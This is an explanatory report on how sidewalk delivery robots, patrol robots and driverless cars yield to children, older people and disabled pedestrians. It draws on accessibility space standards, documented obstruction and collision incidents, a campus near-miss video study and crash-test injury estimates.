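# How robots and driverless vehicles should yield to vulnerable people in public spaces

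## What does it mean for a robot to yield, and who depends on it?

Mobile robots now share sidewalks, crosswalks, streets and corridors with people who had no say in whether to allow them. Sidewalk robots carry restaurant meals, patrol robots film parking garages, driverless cars pick up passengers, and other machines run errands in shops and hospitals. A robot yields when it changes course, speed or position so that a person can continue safely without having to adapt. This requires more than avoiding a collision. If a delivery robot stops on a curb ramp, the short slope between street and sidewalk, while a wheelchair user waits at the bottom, it has not yielded, because the wheelchair user is still in the street.

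The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has begun a series of documents, ISO 4448, on public-area mobile robots (PMRs). The first volume, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), defines a PMR as a wheeled or legged ground device that travels public pathways without visible human assistance, though it may be remotely controlled. It defines a bystander as a person near a PMR who is uninvolved, inattentive, unprotected or untrained with regard to the robot's task. Meeting one of these conditions is enough, so nearly everyone on a sidewalk is a bystander, including a robotics engineer walking home while reading a phone.

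Factories and warehouses have used guided vehicles since the 1950s. *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's guide for US transport planners, points out that warehouse staff receive training on the machines around them, and that industrial standards govern how those machines slow down and stop. Pedestrians get no such training, and no comparable standard covered sidewalks when the center wrote the guide.

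### The machines

A typical sidewalk robot is a lidded box on wheels. Most US state laws call it a personal delivery device (PDD). The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center says most are 2 to 3.5 feet tall and about 2 feet wide, weigh 50 to 200 pounds empty, and move at 1.5 to 3.5 mph. Starship, which has made more than 7 million deliveries, says in *Who we are* that its robot weighs 83 pounds and travels at about 4 mph. The Starship robot in the Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* entry is 22.4 inches wide and 27.4 inches long (569 by 697 mm).

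Newer models are often heavier and faster. The Avride robots that carry Uber Eats orders in Philadelphia weigh about 150 pounds empty and reach 5 mph, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Uber Eats robots are now rolling around Philly, delivering food*. Coco's second-generation robot can reach 13 mph on streets and in bike lanes but goes much slower on sidewalks (Jones, 2026, *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*). DoorDash's Dot, built for roads, bike lanes and sidewalks (DoorDash, 2025), has a top speed of 20 mph, which the company presumably keeps for the road. It weighs 350 pounds and stands nearly five feet tall, according to *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025). The energy of a moving object grows with its weight and with the square of its speed, so a Dot at full speed has about a hundred times as much energy as a Starship robot at full speed.

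These figures bear on an early argument for the Starship design that helped launch the industry. The argument, published on Robohub, held that sidewalk robots would be too slow and light to injure anyone, and that it would matter little if one had to pause near children or wait for a remote operator. The claim about injury fits an 83-pound robot much better than a 350-pound one. Pausing does matter when a robot stops on a curb ramp, whatever it weighs.

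Patrol robots are bulkier but slow. Knightscope's K5 is 64.6 inches high and 34.9 inches wide, weighs 420 pounds, and has a top speed of 3 mph. Hayward, California, put an earlier version to work in a public parking garage and planned to use it later on the grounds of a library and a plaza, according to the city's *Security robot comes to downtown Hayward*.

Driverless cars are the size and weight of ordinary passenger cars, and pedestrians meet them mainly at crosswalks and at the curb. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, had about 3,000 of them in February 2026. ISO notes that mobile robots already move among air travelers, restaurant customers and hospital visitors indoors, and some can open doors and use elevators. The same firm may run both sidewalk and indoor robots. For example, Serve Robotics, which has deployed more than 2,000 sidewalk robots in the United States, bought the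 hospital-robot maker Diligent Robotics in 2026.

### Software, and the person at the other end

Software does most of the steering. Cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect objects, while satellite positioning and motion sensors track the robot's location. The software uses this information to plan a path. When the robot meets something the software cannot handle, it usually stops. An executive of Serve Robotics told Fortune (2025) about a robot that froze in front of a pet baby goat because its training data had not included one.

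At that point a teleoperator may step in. This person supervises the machine from a distance and can sometimes steer it, typically over live video. *Attune* (2026), a study of how robot operators direct their attention, describes two ways to organize the work. The operator either watches the camera feeds continuously or responds when the system raises an alert.

Starship says that a remote assistant constantly monitors its robots. Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car's software rather than watch the cars, and the software may reject their answers, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla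 gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. None of the seven would disclose how often their staff intervene. Some gave average one-way signal delays, which ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. At 10 mph, a car travels more than four feet in 300 milliseconds.

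Signal delay hardly matters to the wheelchair user at the foot of the ramp compared with how long it takes a person to notice the problem. Under an alert system, nobody notices until the software sends an alert, and a robot that has stopped because someone is in front of it may register no fault to report. Dot is an even harder case because Klebanov found that it had no remote operation at launch and that DoorDash would have to send field staff to a robot in trouble.

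*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found through fieldwork that human operators quietly followed delivery robots that appeared to travel alone. A nearby operator can clear a blocked ramp in seconds, so a trial with operators present is weak evidence of how the same robots will behave without them.

### What yielding is not

Starship's public description shows how a robot can stop instead of yielding. Starship says its robot slows for an object beside it and halts for an object in front. When it meets a pedestrian, it either steers around them or stops "until the route has cleared." On the curb ramp, this rule creates a deadlock, because the robot waits for the wheelchair user to leave and the wheelchair user cannot leave the street until the robot moves. The software may well back the robot up after a while, since a company's FAQ omits a great deal, but the published rule only covers avoiding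 collisions.

Obstruction means occupying space that a person needs, whether or not there is any contact. A robot can obstruct people who arrive long after it stops. For example, a robot that breaks down on a ramp at three in the morning and is still there at six obstructs anyone who needs the ramp then.

A robot can leave a ramp clear without having yielded. Suppose it reaches the ramp just before a wheelchair user and drives up it, so that the user has to brake in the crosswalk. The robot touches nobody and leaves the ramp free behind it, but only the user had to adapt. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center similarly asks planners to ensure that people can move between road and sidewalk without having to accommodate a robot.

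Right of way, by contrast, is a legal priority that exists before anyone moves. ISO compares a PMR to a bicycle, which has no social rights but can have the right of way in traffic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Pennsylvania's statute treats delivery robots as pedestrians but requires them to yield to pedestrians. So a robot in a crosswalk might have priority over a turning car while having to yield to the wheelchair user beside it. A robot can still give way when it has priority, and a requirement to yield does not ensure that it will actually move off the ramp.

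### Who needs the machine to give way

An agile adult with good eyesight can easily walk around a stopped robot. Yielding matters to people who would find it slow, dangerous or impossible to adapt, because they depend on the robot to do it.

A parked car can hide a small child from a driverless car's sensors until the child is already in the road, a problem engineers call occlusion. A child who has been walking straight may also suddenly turn and run, so any prediction based on the last second of movement would be wrong. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center warns that detection software trained on too few examples of children, Black pedestrians or women may fail to yield to them.

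Older people often walk more slowly and take longer to sidestep, and a fall that would bruise a younger person can break their hip. A robot travelling at 4 mph will overtake many of them from behind. Street design already makes some allowance for slow walkers. The U.S. Access Board, which writes federal accessibility guidelines, bases crossing times at signals on a walking speed meant to give disabled pedestrians enough time. A machine programmed to expect a brisk adult pace would remove that allowance.

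People who use wheelchairs or mobility scooters cannot turn sideways or step off a curb, so they need a continuous width of pavement and a curb cut at each corner. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites research by Bennett and colleagues on delivery robots that blocked a curb cut and kept a wheelchair user from getting back onto the sidewalk. A wheelchair user in Pittsburgh reported this problem in 2019.

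Small electric robots make little noise, so blind pedestrians may not notice one until it is within reach of their white cane. Guide dogs have no training with robots. One participant in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), an interview study of people with visual impairments, had heard of stalemates in which neither the dog nor the robot would move over. The account is secondhand, but it resembles the curb-ramp deadlock between a robot and a wheelchair user. All the participants wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center found that most state rules require lights visible from hundreds of feet away but do not require sound.

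Deaf people cannot hear a beep or a spoken warning from behind, and a person who is both deaf and blind gets nothing from a light or a sound. The title of one study of robots in crowded streets, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), is phrased as a robot asking pedestrians to yield to it. A blind person who hears such a request will not know which way to step, and a wheelchair user who understands it may have nowhere to go. Signals are worth having, but a robot that moves out of the way serves all of these people without relying on them to perceive or act on a message.

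### How much room a person needs

Accessibility standards specify how much space people need to get around. The U.S. Access Board's *Public Right-of-Way Accessibility Guidelines* cover sidewalks and crossings. Older federal rules for buildings and their grounds, including the *Uniform Federal Accessibility Standards (UFAS)* reproduced by Corada, give the width a moving wheelchair takes up.

| Where | Minimum space | Source |
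|---|---|---|
| Person walking, or almost any wheelchair user, over a short distance | 32 in wide | Corada |
| Accessible route on a building site | 36 in wide; 32 in for a stretch of no more than 24 in | Corada |
| Two wheelchairs passing each other | 60 in wide | Corada |
| Pedestrian route along a street | 48 in wide, not counting the curb | U.S. Access Board |
| Passing space, where that route is under 60 in wide | 60 × 60 in, at least every 200 ft | U.S. Access Board |
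| Curb ramp | 48 in wide, without flared sides; slope generally 1:12 at most | U.S. Access Board |
| Landing at the top of a ramp that meets the curb head-on, where a person must turn | 48 × 48 in | U.S. Access Board |

The street guidelines took effect in October 2023, but according to the U.S. Access Board, they become mandatory only when other federal agencies adopt them in their own regulations. Many older sidewalks are narrower.

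The museum's Starship robot is 22.4 inches wide, so even at the edge of a 48-inch route it leaves only 25.6 inches, and a wheelchair user who needs 32 cannot get by. The building-site rule allows a 32-inch width only for a stretch of 24 inches, and the robot is 27.4 inches long, so by that rule a wheelchair user needs the full 36 inches beside it. That makes 58.4 inches in all, so a 60-inch sidewalk is just wide enough. For a K5 patrol robot, the total is 70.9 inches, close to the low end of the six to eight feet that the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center recommends for passable sidewalks.

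On a minimum-width route, the robot has to go to a passing space, because pulling over does not help. If the only passing space it can reach is behind it, it may have to back up almost 200 feet, which takes about 34 seconds at 4 mph.

A curb ramp built to the minimum width is no wider than the narrowest permitted route, so a Starship robot in the middle of it leaves less than 13 inches on either side. If someone is already waiting at the bottom, the robot can yield only by going up the ramp and moving clear of the landing. Stopping just past the top of the slope may not be enough, because a wheelchair user who has to turn there also needs the landing.

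## How have sidewalk robots obstructed or hurt people, and how often?

Most of what the public knows about sidewalk-robot incidents comes from people who posted accounts or videos and from the companies' replies. The two sides usually agree about where the robot was but tend to disagree about what happened to the person.

### Waiting on a curb ramp

Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, uses a power wheelchair. On October 21, 2019, she was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, when a Starship robot blocked the curb ramp on the far side. The robot stayed there as the walk signal ran out. She was still in the street when the traffic light turned green, she wrote in a CityLab essay excerpted on the website of NCDJ, a center for disability journalism. She got out by driving up the curb beside the ramp, which jolts her painfully and could have left the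 chair stuck halfway.

Starship apologized the next morning. Its spokesman said the robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that intersection, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*. By evening the company had reviewed video from the robot's camera and dropped the apology. It now said that Ackerman had traveled "past the robot without stopping," according to The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident*. Ackerman answered that she could move past the robot and still be trapped, because she had to change her path around something that should not have been there.

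Her own accounts differ a little. She told the student newspaper that week that she had moved to the side when she saw the robot and reached the sidewalk partly on the sloped part of the curb. Her essay, published the following month, describes a panicked climb outside the ramp with traffic about to move. The video might show how long she spent in the street, but it would not change whether the robot yielded, since both sides say it sat on the ramp while she went around.

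Starship altered its map to leave more room at the intersection and promised to check others on campus. Moss reported in *Food robot testing has resumed* that tests restarted that Friday under human supervision. Changing the map addresses the fault Starship described, because if the map puts the waiting point on the ramp, the robot will stop there even with better sensors. But the change does nothing about a robot that stops on a ramp for another reason, such as a pedestrian ahead. Anat Caspi, who directs an accessible-technology center at the University of Washington, told FreightWaves that engineers were pretty good at avoiding collisions and not very good at "socializing robots."

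Robots do sometimes leave a ramp free. In *My neighborhood is pushing back against sidewalk delivery robots*, a Chicago parent describes one that waited while the family crossed Lincoln Avenue, so their stroller could use the ramp first. Encounters like this rarely make the news, which is one reason news reports cannot show how often robots fail.

### Blocking the path

Two other wheelchair users in Pittsburgh reported trouble that month. Heather Tomko got stuck behind a robot outside Litchfield Towers. The Pitt News reported that she was following the robot and could not pass it, while Pittsburgh City Paper reported that it had stopped in the middle of the sidewalk with no way around on either side. Alisa Grishman had said a few weeks earlier that a robot blocked her on a sidewalk, according to The Spoon, a food-technology site. In total, three wheelchair users complained about one small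 trial within a month. The reports give no count of others who met a robot there without difficulty.

Haben Girma, a deaf-blind disability rights advocate, tested how a sidewalk robot would respond to her in Mountain View, California, where the city council had approved Starship's robots in May 2020. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, she writes that she and her guide dog, Mylo, overtook a robot, walked about ten feet farther, stopped and turned around. The robot stopped about a foot from Mylo's nose. She waited for it to back up or roll away, but it stayed where it was until she walked around it.

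Girma set up this encounter, and a friend filmed it. The robot followed Starship's published rule and waited for the way to clear. When a person stands still facing a robot, its software has little information to tell whether she is curious, lost or waiting for it to move. Backing away would have been safe in all three cases. Girma pointed out that she has full mobility and could step around the robot, whereas a wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk might have had to turn back.

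Robots can also block a sidewalk by clustering, even when no single robot does anything unusual. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that a runner in Chicago filmed several Coco robots clustered on a sidewalk on August 31, 2026. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco said a deployment error had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station. The company said that staff cleared them within minutes and that it had fixed the routing and added safeguards. A robot that leaves just enough room for a wheelchair when it is alone may leave none when another stops beside it, so the fleet's routing software needs to limit how many robots it sends down the same stretch at once.

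### Misjudging a moving person

On July 7, 2016, a Knightscope K5 patrol robot and a small child collided at a shopping center in Palo Alto, California. In its account, published six days later, Knightscope (2016) said that the child left his guardians and ran toward the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into the front of the robot, which stopped, and he fell. He had a scraped leg and a bruise with minor swelling. The company called it a "freakish accident" and apologized.

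Failure First's *Sidewalk robots vs people who need sidewalks*, a later catalog of incidents, gives a harsher account than Knightscope's, in which the K5 knocked down a 16-month-old and ran over the child's foot. This summary is secondhand, so it cannot refute the company's report. Knightscope said that the sensors registered no vibration alert and that the motors did not fault, as they would have if the robot had met an obstacle. But it also said that the child hit the machine. By that account, a K5 can touch a toddler without detecting the contact, so the absence of an alert is poor evidence about what happened to his foot.

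Both versions show why it is risky for a robot to veer to avoid a running child, who may also change direction. If the robot had stopped early, only the child's movement would have been unpredictable. Stopping would have had little downside, since Knightscope said the robot typically traveled at about 1 mph.

On September 12, 2025, a Serve delivery robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding his mobility scooter on a West Hollywood sidewalk. He filmed it on his phone. In KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney says that when he finally passed the robot, it cut him off and stopped, so his scooter hit it from behind, and that it then backed into him.

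Serve accepted much of this. In a statement quoted in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, the company said the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield "instead caused the robot to impede their way." When the robot sensed a pedestrian close by, it stopped completely, which Serve called its fail-safe state. Chaney was accelerating to get around the robot and ran into it. He said his chair had malfunctioned ever since. Serve said it regretted the incident and would improve the robots' navigation.

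Serve's statement describes the result of the error but not how it arose. One possible cause is the kind of mutual correction that happens when two people meet in a corridor, step to the same side, and then both switch sides at once. For example, the robot's software might predict that a scooter will pass on the left and move the robot right, just as the rider steers for a gap on the right. The software then updates its prediction and moves the robot left, as the rider also gives up and turns left. Each correction makes sense given the last second of motion, but together they look like deliberate blocking. Chaney said that the robot's movements "seemed really intentional."

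The final stop was a separate mistake. Stopping is a safe default when the robot is heading toward someone, but it forces anyone close behind to stop too. A scooter going 4 mph covers nearly six feet in a second. If the robot stops suddenly with less space than that behind it, many riders will hit it before they can brake.

The video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, and many commenters accused Chaney of staging the collision. He received death threats. Others who have had a bad encounter may reasonably decide not to post about it.

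A third person was hurt in Chicago in the fall of 2025. A 33-year-old man said he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot, according to *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a Chicago Tribune story carried by GovTech. A Serve representative said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the robot was moving. Someone watching a bus can easily miss a robot two feet high, and people routinely run for buses on city sidewalks. Other injury claims are still allegations, such as those of a parking attendant in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) and a New Jersey cyclist in Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026).

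### Reversing, and the remote operator

Chaney's claim that the robot backed into him is the clearest report of a robot reversing unexpectedly. KABC says the footage shows the robot hitting him repeatedly. Serve's statement covers the blocking and the stop but does not mention reversing. Both accounts could be true if the scooter ran into the stopped robot and the robot then backed up, perhaps to make room.

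Reversing is hard to rule out, because a robot sometimes has to back up to clear a ramp, and Girma was waiting for the robot to do that. To reverse safely, a robot needs sensors that cover the space behind it as well as in front, and it needs to check that nobody has moved into that space since it stopped, as somebody almost certainly has after a collision from behind.

None of the companies publicly blamed a remote operator for any of these incidents, but that is only weak evidence that operators played no part. A bystander's video looks the same whether software or a remote operator is steering. Only the company's logs can show who had control, what the camera picture included and how delayed it was. An operator may also err by doing nothing, and one who relied on alerts might never have looked at the robot on Forbes Avenue.

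### Misreading signals and glass

The incident with the most injuries was a collision between a delivery robot and a bus in Tallinn, Estonia. At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, the robot entered a crosswalk against a red light. The bus driver braked hard, causing standing passengers to fall, but the bus still hit the robot. Up to nine passengers were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

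Starship operated the robot for the delivery company Bolt. Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. The city's transport company said the robot had left the scene, but Starship replied that telemetry showed the robot had stayed in a safe spot beside the road for several minutes.

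A software change could reduce this risk even if the robot's vision is imperfect. When the robot can't reliably tell which light it is detecting, it can remain on the sidewalk until a second cue, such as stationary traffic, suggests that crossing is safe. It would have to stay off the ramp while it waits. In an earlier, milder collision in Tallinn in April 2020, a delivery robot struck the wheel of a turning bus, and nobody was hurt.

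Two delivery robots crashed into glass panels at Chicago bus shelters in March 2026. Security footage shows a Serve robot rolling straight into a side panel, which shattered over it. Two days later, a Coco robot broke a panel at another shelter. Coco said this was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. Both companies were still investigating when the Tribune reported the crashes. The robots may have failed to detect the glass, which lets through much of the light that cameras and lidar rely on. The Tribune mentions no injuries, but a crash like these could hurt someone sitting or leaning behind a panel.

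### Near misses on a university campus

News stories cannot show how often ordinary encounters go wrong, because that requires watching a place and counting every encounter. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) did this for *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* at Northern Arizona University, where Starship had introduced 30 robots in 2019. They mounted cameras at ten busy spots for five days in the fall of 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video from mealtimes and class changes.

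Gehrke and colleagues measured post-encroachment time, the gap between one traveler leaving the point where two paths cross and the other arriving there. They classed gaps of 1.5 seconds or less as dangerous conflicts, gaps of more than 1.5 and up to 3 seconds as moderate conflicts, and gaps of 3 to 5 seconds as normal. They ignored longer gaps. Two researchers reviewed every clip that contained a robot and excluded encounters that a person had started on purpose.

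| Who reached the spot first | Dangerous | Moderate | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, then pedestrian | 28 | 36 | 31 |
| Pedestrian, then robot | 10 | 18 | 46 |
| Robot, then cyclist | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Cyclist, then robot | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 66 | 86 |

In twelve of the dangerous conflicts, the gap was zero, meaning the robot either touched a person or was directly beneath a person's body. The published figures do not separate the two.

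Gehrke and colleagues recorded 66 moderate conflicts but did not assign blame in the ordinary sense. They counted whoever reached the spot first as having initiated the conflict, which was the robot in 57% of all interactions. A robot that had been rolling in plain view for ten seconds would count as the initiator if a student then walked close behind it. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, gives the number of moderate conflicts as 60 and says that the robots were mostly to blame.

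Still, in the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a more severe conflict were nearly six times as high when the robot arrived first as when the pedestrian did (95% confidence interval roughly three to thirteen). Meeting head-on about halved the odds, probably because people could see the robot coming. So crossing just in front of a pedestrian looks worse than passing just behind one, even when the paths are otherwise identical.

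In the same report's table of evasive maneuvers, 113 of the 169 pedestrians, about two-thirds, changed course or speed around a robot, and nearly all of them swerved. The robot may often have adapted as well. No robot or person reversed in any of the 201 recorded interactions, nine of which involved people on scooters or similar devices. People also swerve around each other, and the study did not measure encounters between pedestrians for comparison, so it cannot show how much extra swerving the robots caused.

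The word "dangerous" should also be read with caution, because the researchers took the 1.5-second threshold from studies of bicycles and road vehicles and acknowledged that their cutoffs were somewhat arbitrary. In 1.5 seconds, a car at 25 mph travels 55 feet, while a robot at 4 mph travels less than nine feet. In the dangerous conflicts where the robot arrived first, half of the 28 pedestrians took no evasive action. Some may not have noticed the robot, and others may have seen that it would be gone by the time they arrived. If only conflicts with a late or forced reaction count as near misses, there were fewer than 40.

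The study's average counts imply roughly one dangerous conflict for every 75 robot passes. This assumes that each site contributed the same number of hours of reviewed video, which would give about 3,000 passes in total. The true rate was probably lower, because the observers counted only robots that crossed one edge of each site and so probably missed some passes. The reviewed video also came from the busiest periods of the day.

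Path width alone did not predict dangerous conflicts. The worst site was almost 21 feet wide but had three intersecting paths, and it had 14 of the 38 dangerous conflicts with pedestrians. The narrowest site, at 6.9 feet, had only four pedestrian interactions, none of them dangerous. Gehrke and colleagues recommended routes with fewer busy crossings and enough width for robots to overtake slow walkers without making them change course.

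The video study took place on a campus full of young adults, where sharing a path with a robot is easy. In the team's survey at the same university, 96% of respondents were 18 to 24. The video study did not report results for disabled people, and its method would miss many of the failures that affect them most. Post-encroachment time requires two paths that cross within seconds, so if a wheelchair user waits a minute for a robot to leave a ramp, the gap is either too long to count or never occurs. The study would also have excluded Girma's standoff because she started it.

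Other field studies describe behavior without giving rates. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. Researchers in Pittsburgh saw delivery robots occasionally distract and obstruct people, and saw passersby rescue robots that could not move. A team in Tallinn saw people free robots from snow. In Aachen, Germany, children explored a mock delivery robot while some adults resisted its presence. In Utrecht, most people ignored a prototype, but a few fled from it.

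Yu and colleagues studied 117 TikTok videos of delivery robots and more than 2,000 comments. Such videos show rare events that a week of filming would miss, but people choose what to post and may stage it. *Navigating Shared Space*, a preliminary field study in West Hollywood, recorded when pedestrians veered, stopped or moved closer to the street near a robot. Future studies should count movements toward the street separately, because they are more dangerous than stepping toward a wall.

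### Two counts from Chicago

In Chicago, residents have reported far more incidents than the robot companies have. Coco and Serve reported a handful of safety incidents to the city for 2025, over nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles. More than 3,300 people signed a petition called "No Sidewalk Bots," and nearly a third of them, roughly 1,000, added an incident report. The reported incidents include feet being run over, near-collisions, blocked entryways and noise.

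If "a handful" means five, the companies' figure works out to one incident per 6,000 miles. Dividing the same mileage by the 1,000 petition entries gives one entry per 30 miles, which is 200 times as high, but neither figure is a real rate.

The companies can only report what they know about and consider a safety incident. A robot that blocks a doorway for five minutes and then moves on may leave nothing in the logs that looks like a fault. But some of the reported incidents involved no harm to a bystander. One concerned a Coco robot recovered from a canal, and another three Serve robots that had been flipped over.

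The petition, by contrast, could overcount incidents. People who had a bad encounter had more reason to find and sign it than people who walked past a robot without trouble. Several signers could describe the same event, and an entry about noise counts as much as one about an injured foot. The petition and the mileage may also cover different periods. The mileage is for 2025, but signers could describe anything since 2024, when Coco's robots were already in Chicago.

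Miles are also the wrong unit for measuring obstruction. A robot parked on a ramp adds no miles, so a company could halve its incidents per mile by driving twice as far and blocking just as many ramps. Counting encounters would be better, provided that the count separated wheelchair users and blind pedestrians from everyone else. Suppose that one passerby in 200 uses a wheelchair and that robots block a tenth of those wheelchair users. The overall figure of one blocked person in 2,000 would sound reassuring, but wheelchair users would have a one-in-ten chance of being blocked.

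Chicago could estimate much more accurately how often robots obstruct people by combining the robots' location logs with independent video from a random sample of corners. Observers could count the people who needed the space a robot occupied and how many of them had to wait or turn around. The existing numbers show only that complaints are common and that companies report few incidents, so the true rate could be almost anywhere in between.

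### What a small robot can do to a body

There are too few documented injuries to show how badly a robot can hurt someone, so researchers have used crash dummies. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) ran a small wheeled robot into two dummies at a Swiss car-testing center. One represented a 15 kg child aged about three to five, and the other an average-sized American man. The robot weighed 60 kg (132 pounds) alone, or 133 kg with a dummy passenger to represent a ridden mobility device. A "serious" injury here means level 3 or above on the injury scale used in car safety tests.

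| Impact | 1.0 m/s (2.2 mph) | 1.5 m/s (3.3 mph) | 3.1 m/s (6.9 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's chest, 60 kg robot: serious injury | No significant risk | No significant risk | 32.4% |
| Child's chest, 133 kg robot: serious injury | No significant risk | No significant risk | 50.8% |
| Child's head, 133 kg robot: serious injury | Very low | Very low | 14% |
| Adult's shin, 133 kg robot: fracture | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

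The speeds are closing speeds, meaning the robot's speed plus the pedestrian's as they move toward each other. A robot going 1.5 m/s and an adult walking toward it at 1.6 m/s have a closing speed of 3.1 m/s, although neither is moving faster than a brisk walk. A delivery robot going 7 km/h reaches the same closing speed if a child trots toward it at about 4 km/h.

A first way to compare robots is by kinetic energy, which is half the mass in kilograms times the square of the speed in meters per second. Policy Options describes typical delivery robots as weighing up to 45 kg and going up to 7 km/h (1.94 m/s). At those limits, a robot has ½ × 45 × 1.94², or about 85 joules. A 60 kg robot at 11 km/h (3.06 m/s), close to the speed of the fastest crash tests, has ½ × 60 × 3.06², or about 280 joules. That is 3.3 times as much energy for a robot that weighs only a third more.

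When a heavy robot hits a light person, injury depends more on the effective mass of the collision than on the robot's energy, because the robot keeps most of that energy and rolls on. Paez-Granados and Billard calculate effective mass as 1 ÷ (1/robot mass + 1/head mass). For the child dummy's 2.7 kg head, a 20 kg robot gives an effective mass of 2.4 kg, and a 200 kg robot gives only 2.7 kg. This matches their simulations, in which head injuries hardly depended on the robot's weight above about 20 kg. Starship's robot weighs 38 kg (83 pounds), so its low weight does little to protect a child's head.

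For a robot among small children, moving very slowly and padding the front would protect them more than cutting its weight from 60 kg to 40 kg. In the simulations, the risk of a skull fracture for children aged 3 to 12 reached 5% at a closing speed of 1.41 m/s, about 3 mph. Covering the robot in soft rubber cut peak head acceleration by as much as 82%.

Falls are harder to prevent through design. The child dummy's head hit the concrete hard enough to probably cause a serious injury in 7 of 14 trials, and the adult dummy's head did in 1 of 3. This happened in both slow and fast collisions. The dummies could not put out a hand or regain their balance, so the trials show how badly a fall can injure someone, but not how often a collision would cause a fall. Older people are less likely to recover their balance, and Paez-Granados and Billard estimate that people over 70 have 1.7 to 1.9 times the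 baseline risk of a fracture from the same impact to the shin.

These percentages are estimates from a few impacts, often one for each combination of speed and body part. The researchers scaled injury data from adults to a child because data on children are scarce. They also used a hard, flat nylon plate at a chosen height, but a real robot may be rounded and hit lower. The risk at walking speed could be well below the figures in the last column or, for a frail person, above them.

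A robot can also injure someone at low speed by rolling over their foot. At 1 mph, the 420-pound K5 has only about 19 joules of kinetic energy, less than a quarter of the delivery robot's 85. But if one of its wheels rolls over a toddler's foot, the foot bears part of the machine's weight, however slowly it is moving. Chicago residents have reported that robots ran over their feet, and a Serve robot weighs 220 pounds. Keeping the robots farther from people's feet would have prevented those injuries, but a speed limit would not have.

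## How have driverless cars treated children and disabled pedestrians?

A car is heavier and faster than almost any sidewalk robot, so it often has to start yielding to people before they come into view. The best-documented collision between a driverless car and a child shows why, and it started an argument about what kind of human driver a robotaxi should have to match.

### The collision in Santa Monica

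On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes, obtained video from a school surveillance camera and from the car. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives its preliminary findings.

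The car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and headed north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were lined up in the oncoming lane at the same intersection. The girl got out of the last one, moved toward its front and hurried across the street through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb.

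Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. The car braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can seek recalls, reports in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. Police said she crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*.

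The NTSB's version is probably more accurate, since it came later and is based on video. But whether the Suburban was double-parked or waiting in line makes little difference to the information available to the car. In both versions, stopped vehicles hid anyone behind them, next to a school, at the hour when children arrive. The car had also just dropped someone off at the school's front door.

She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. If the car had arrived a few tenths of a second later, it might have missed her.

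Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26001, covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo cars. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians around it. It is also examining how the software is meant to behave in and near school zones, including whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

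In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a Waymo competitor at the time. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car stayed where it was until the girl was out of the road.

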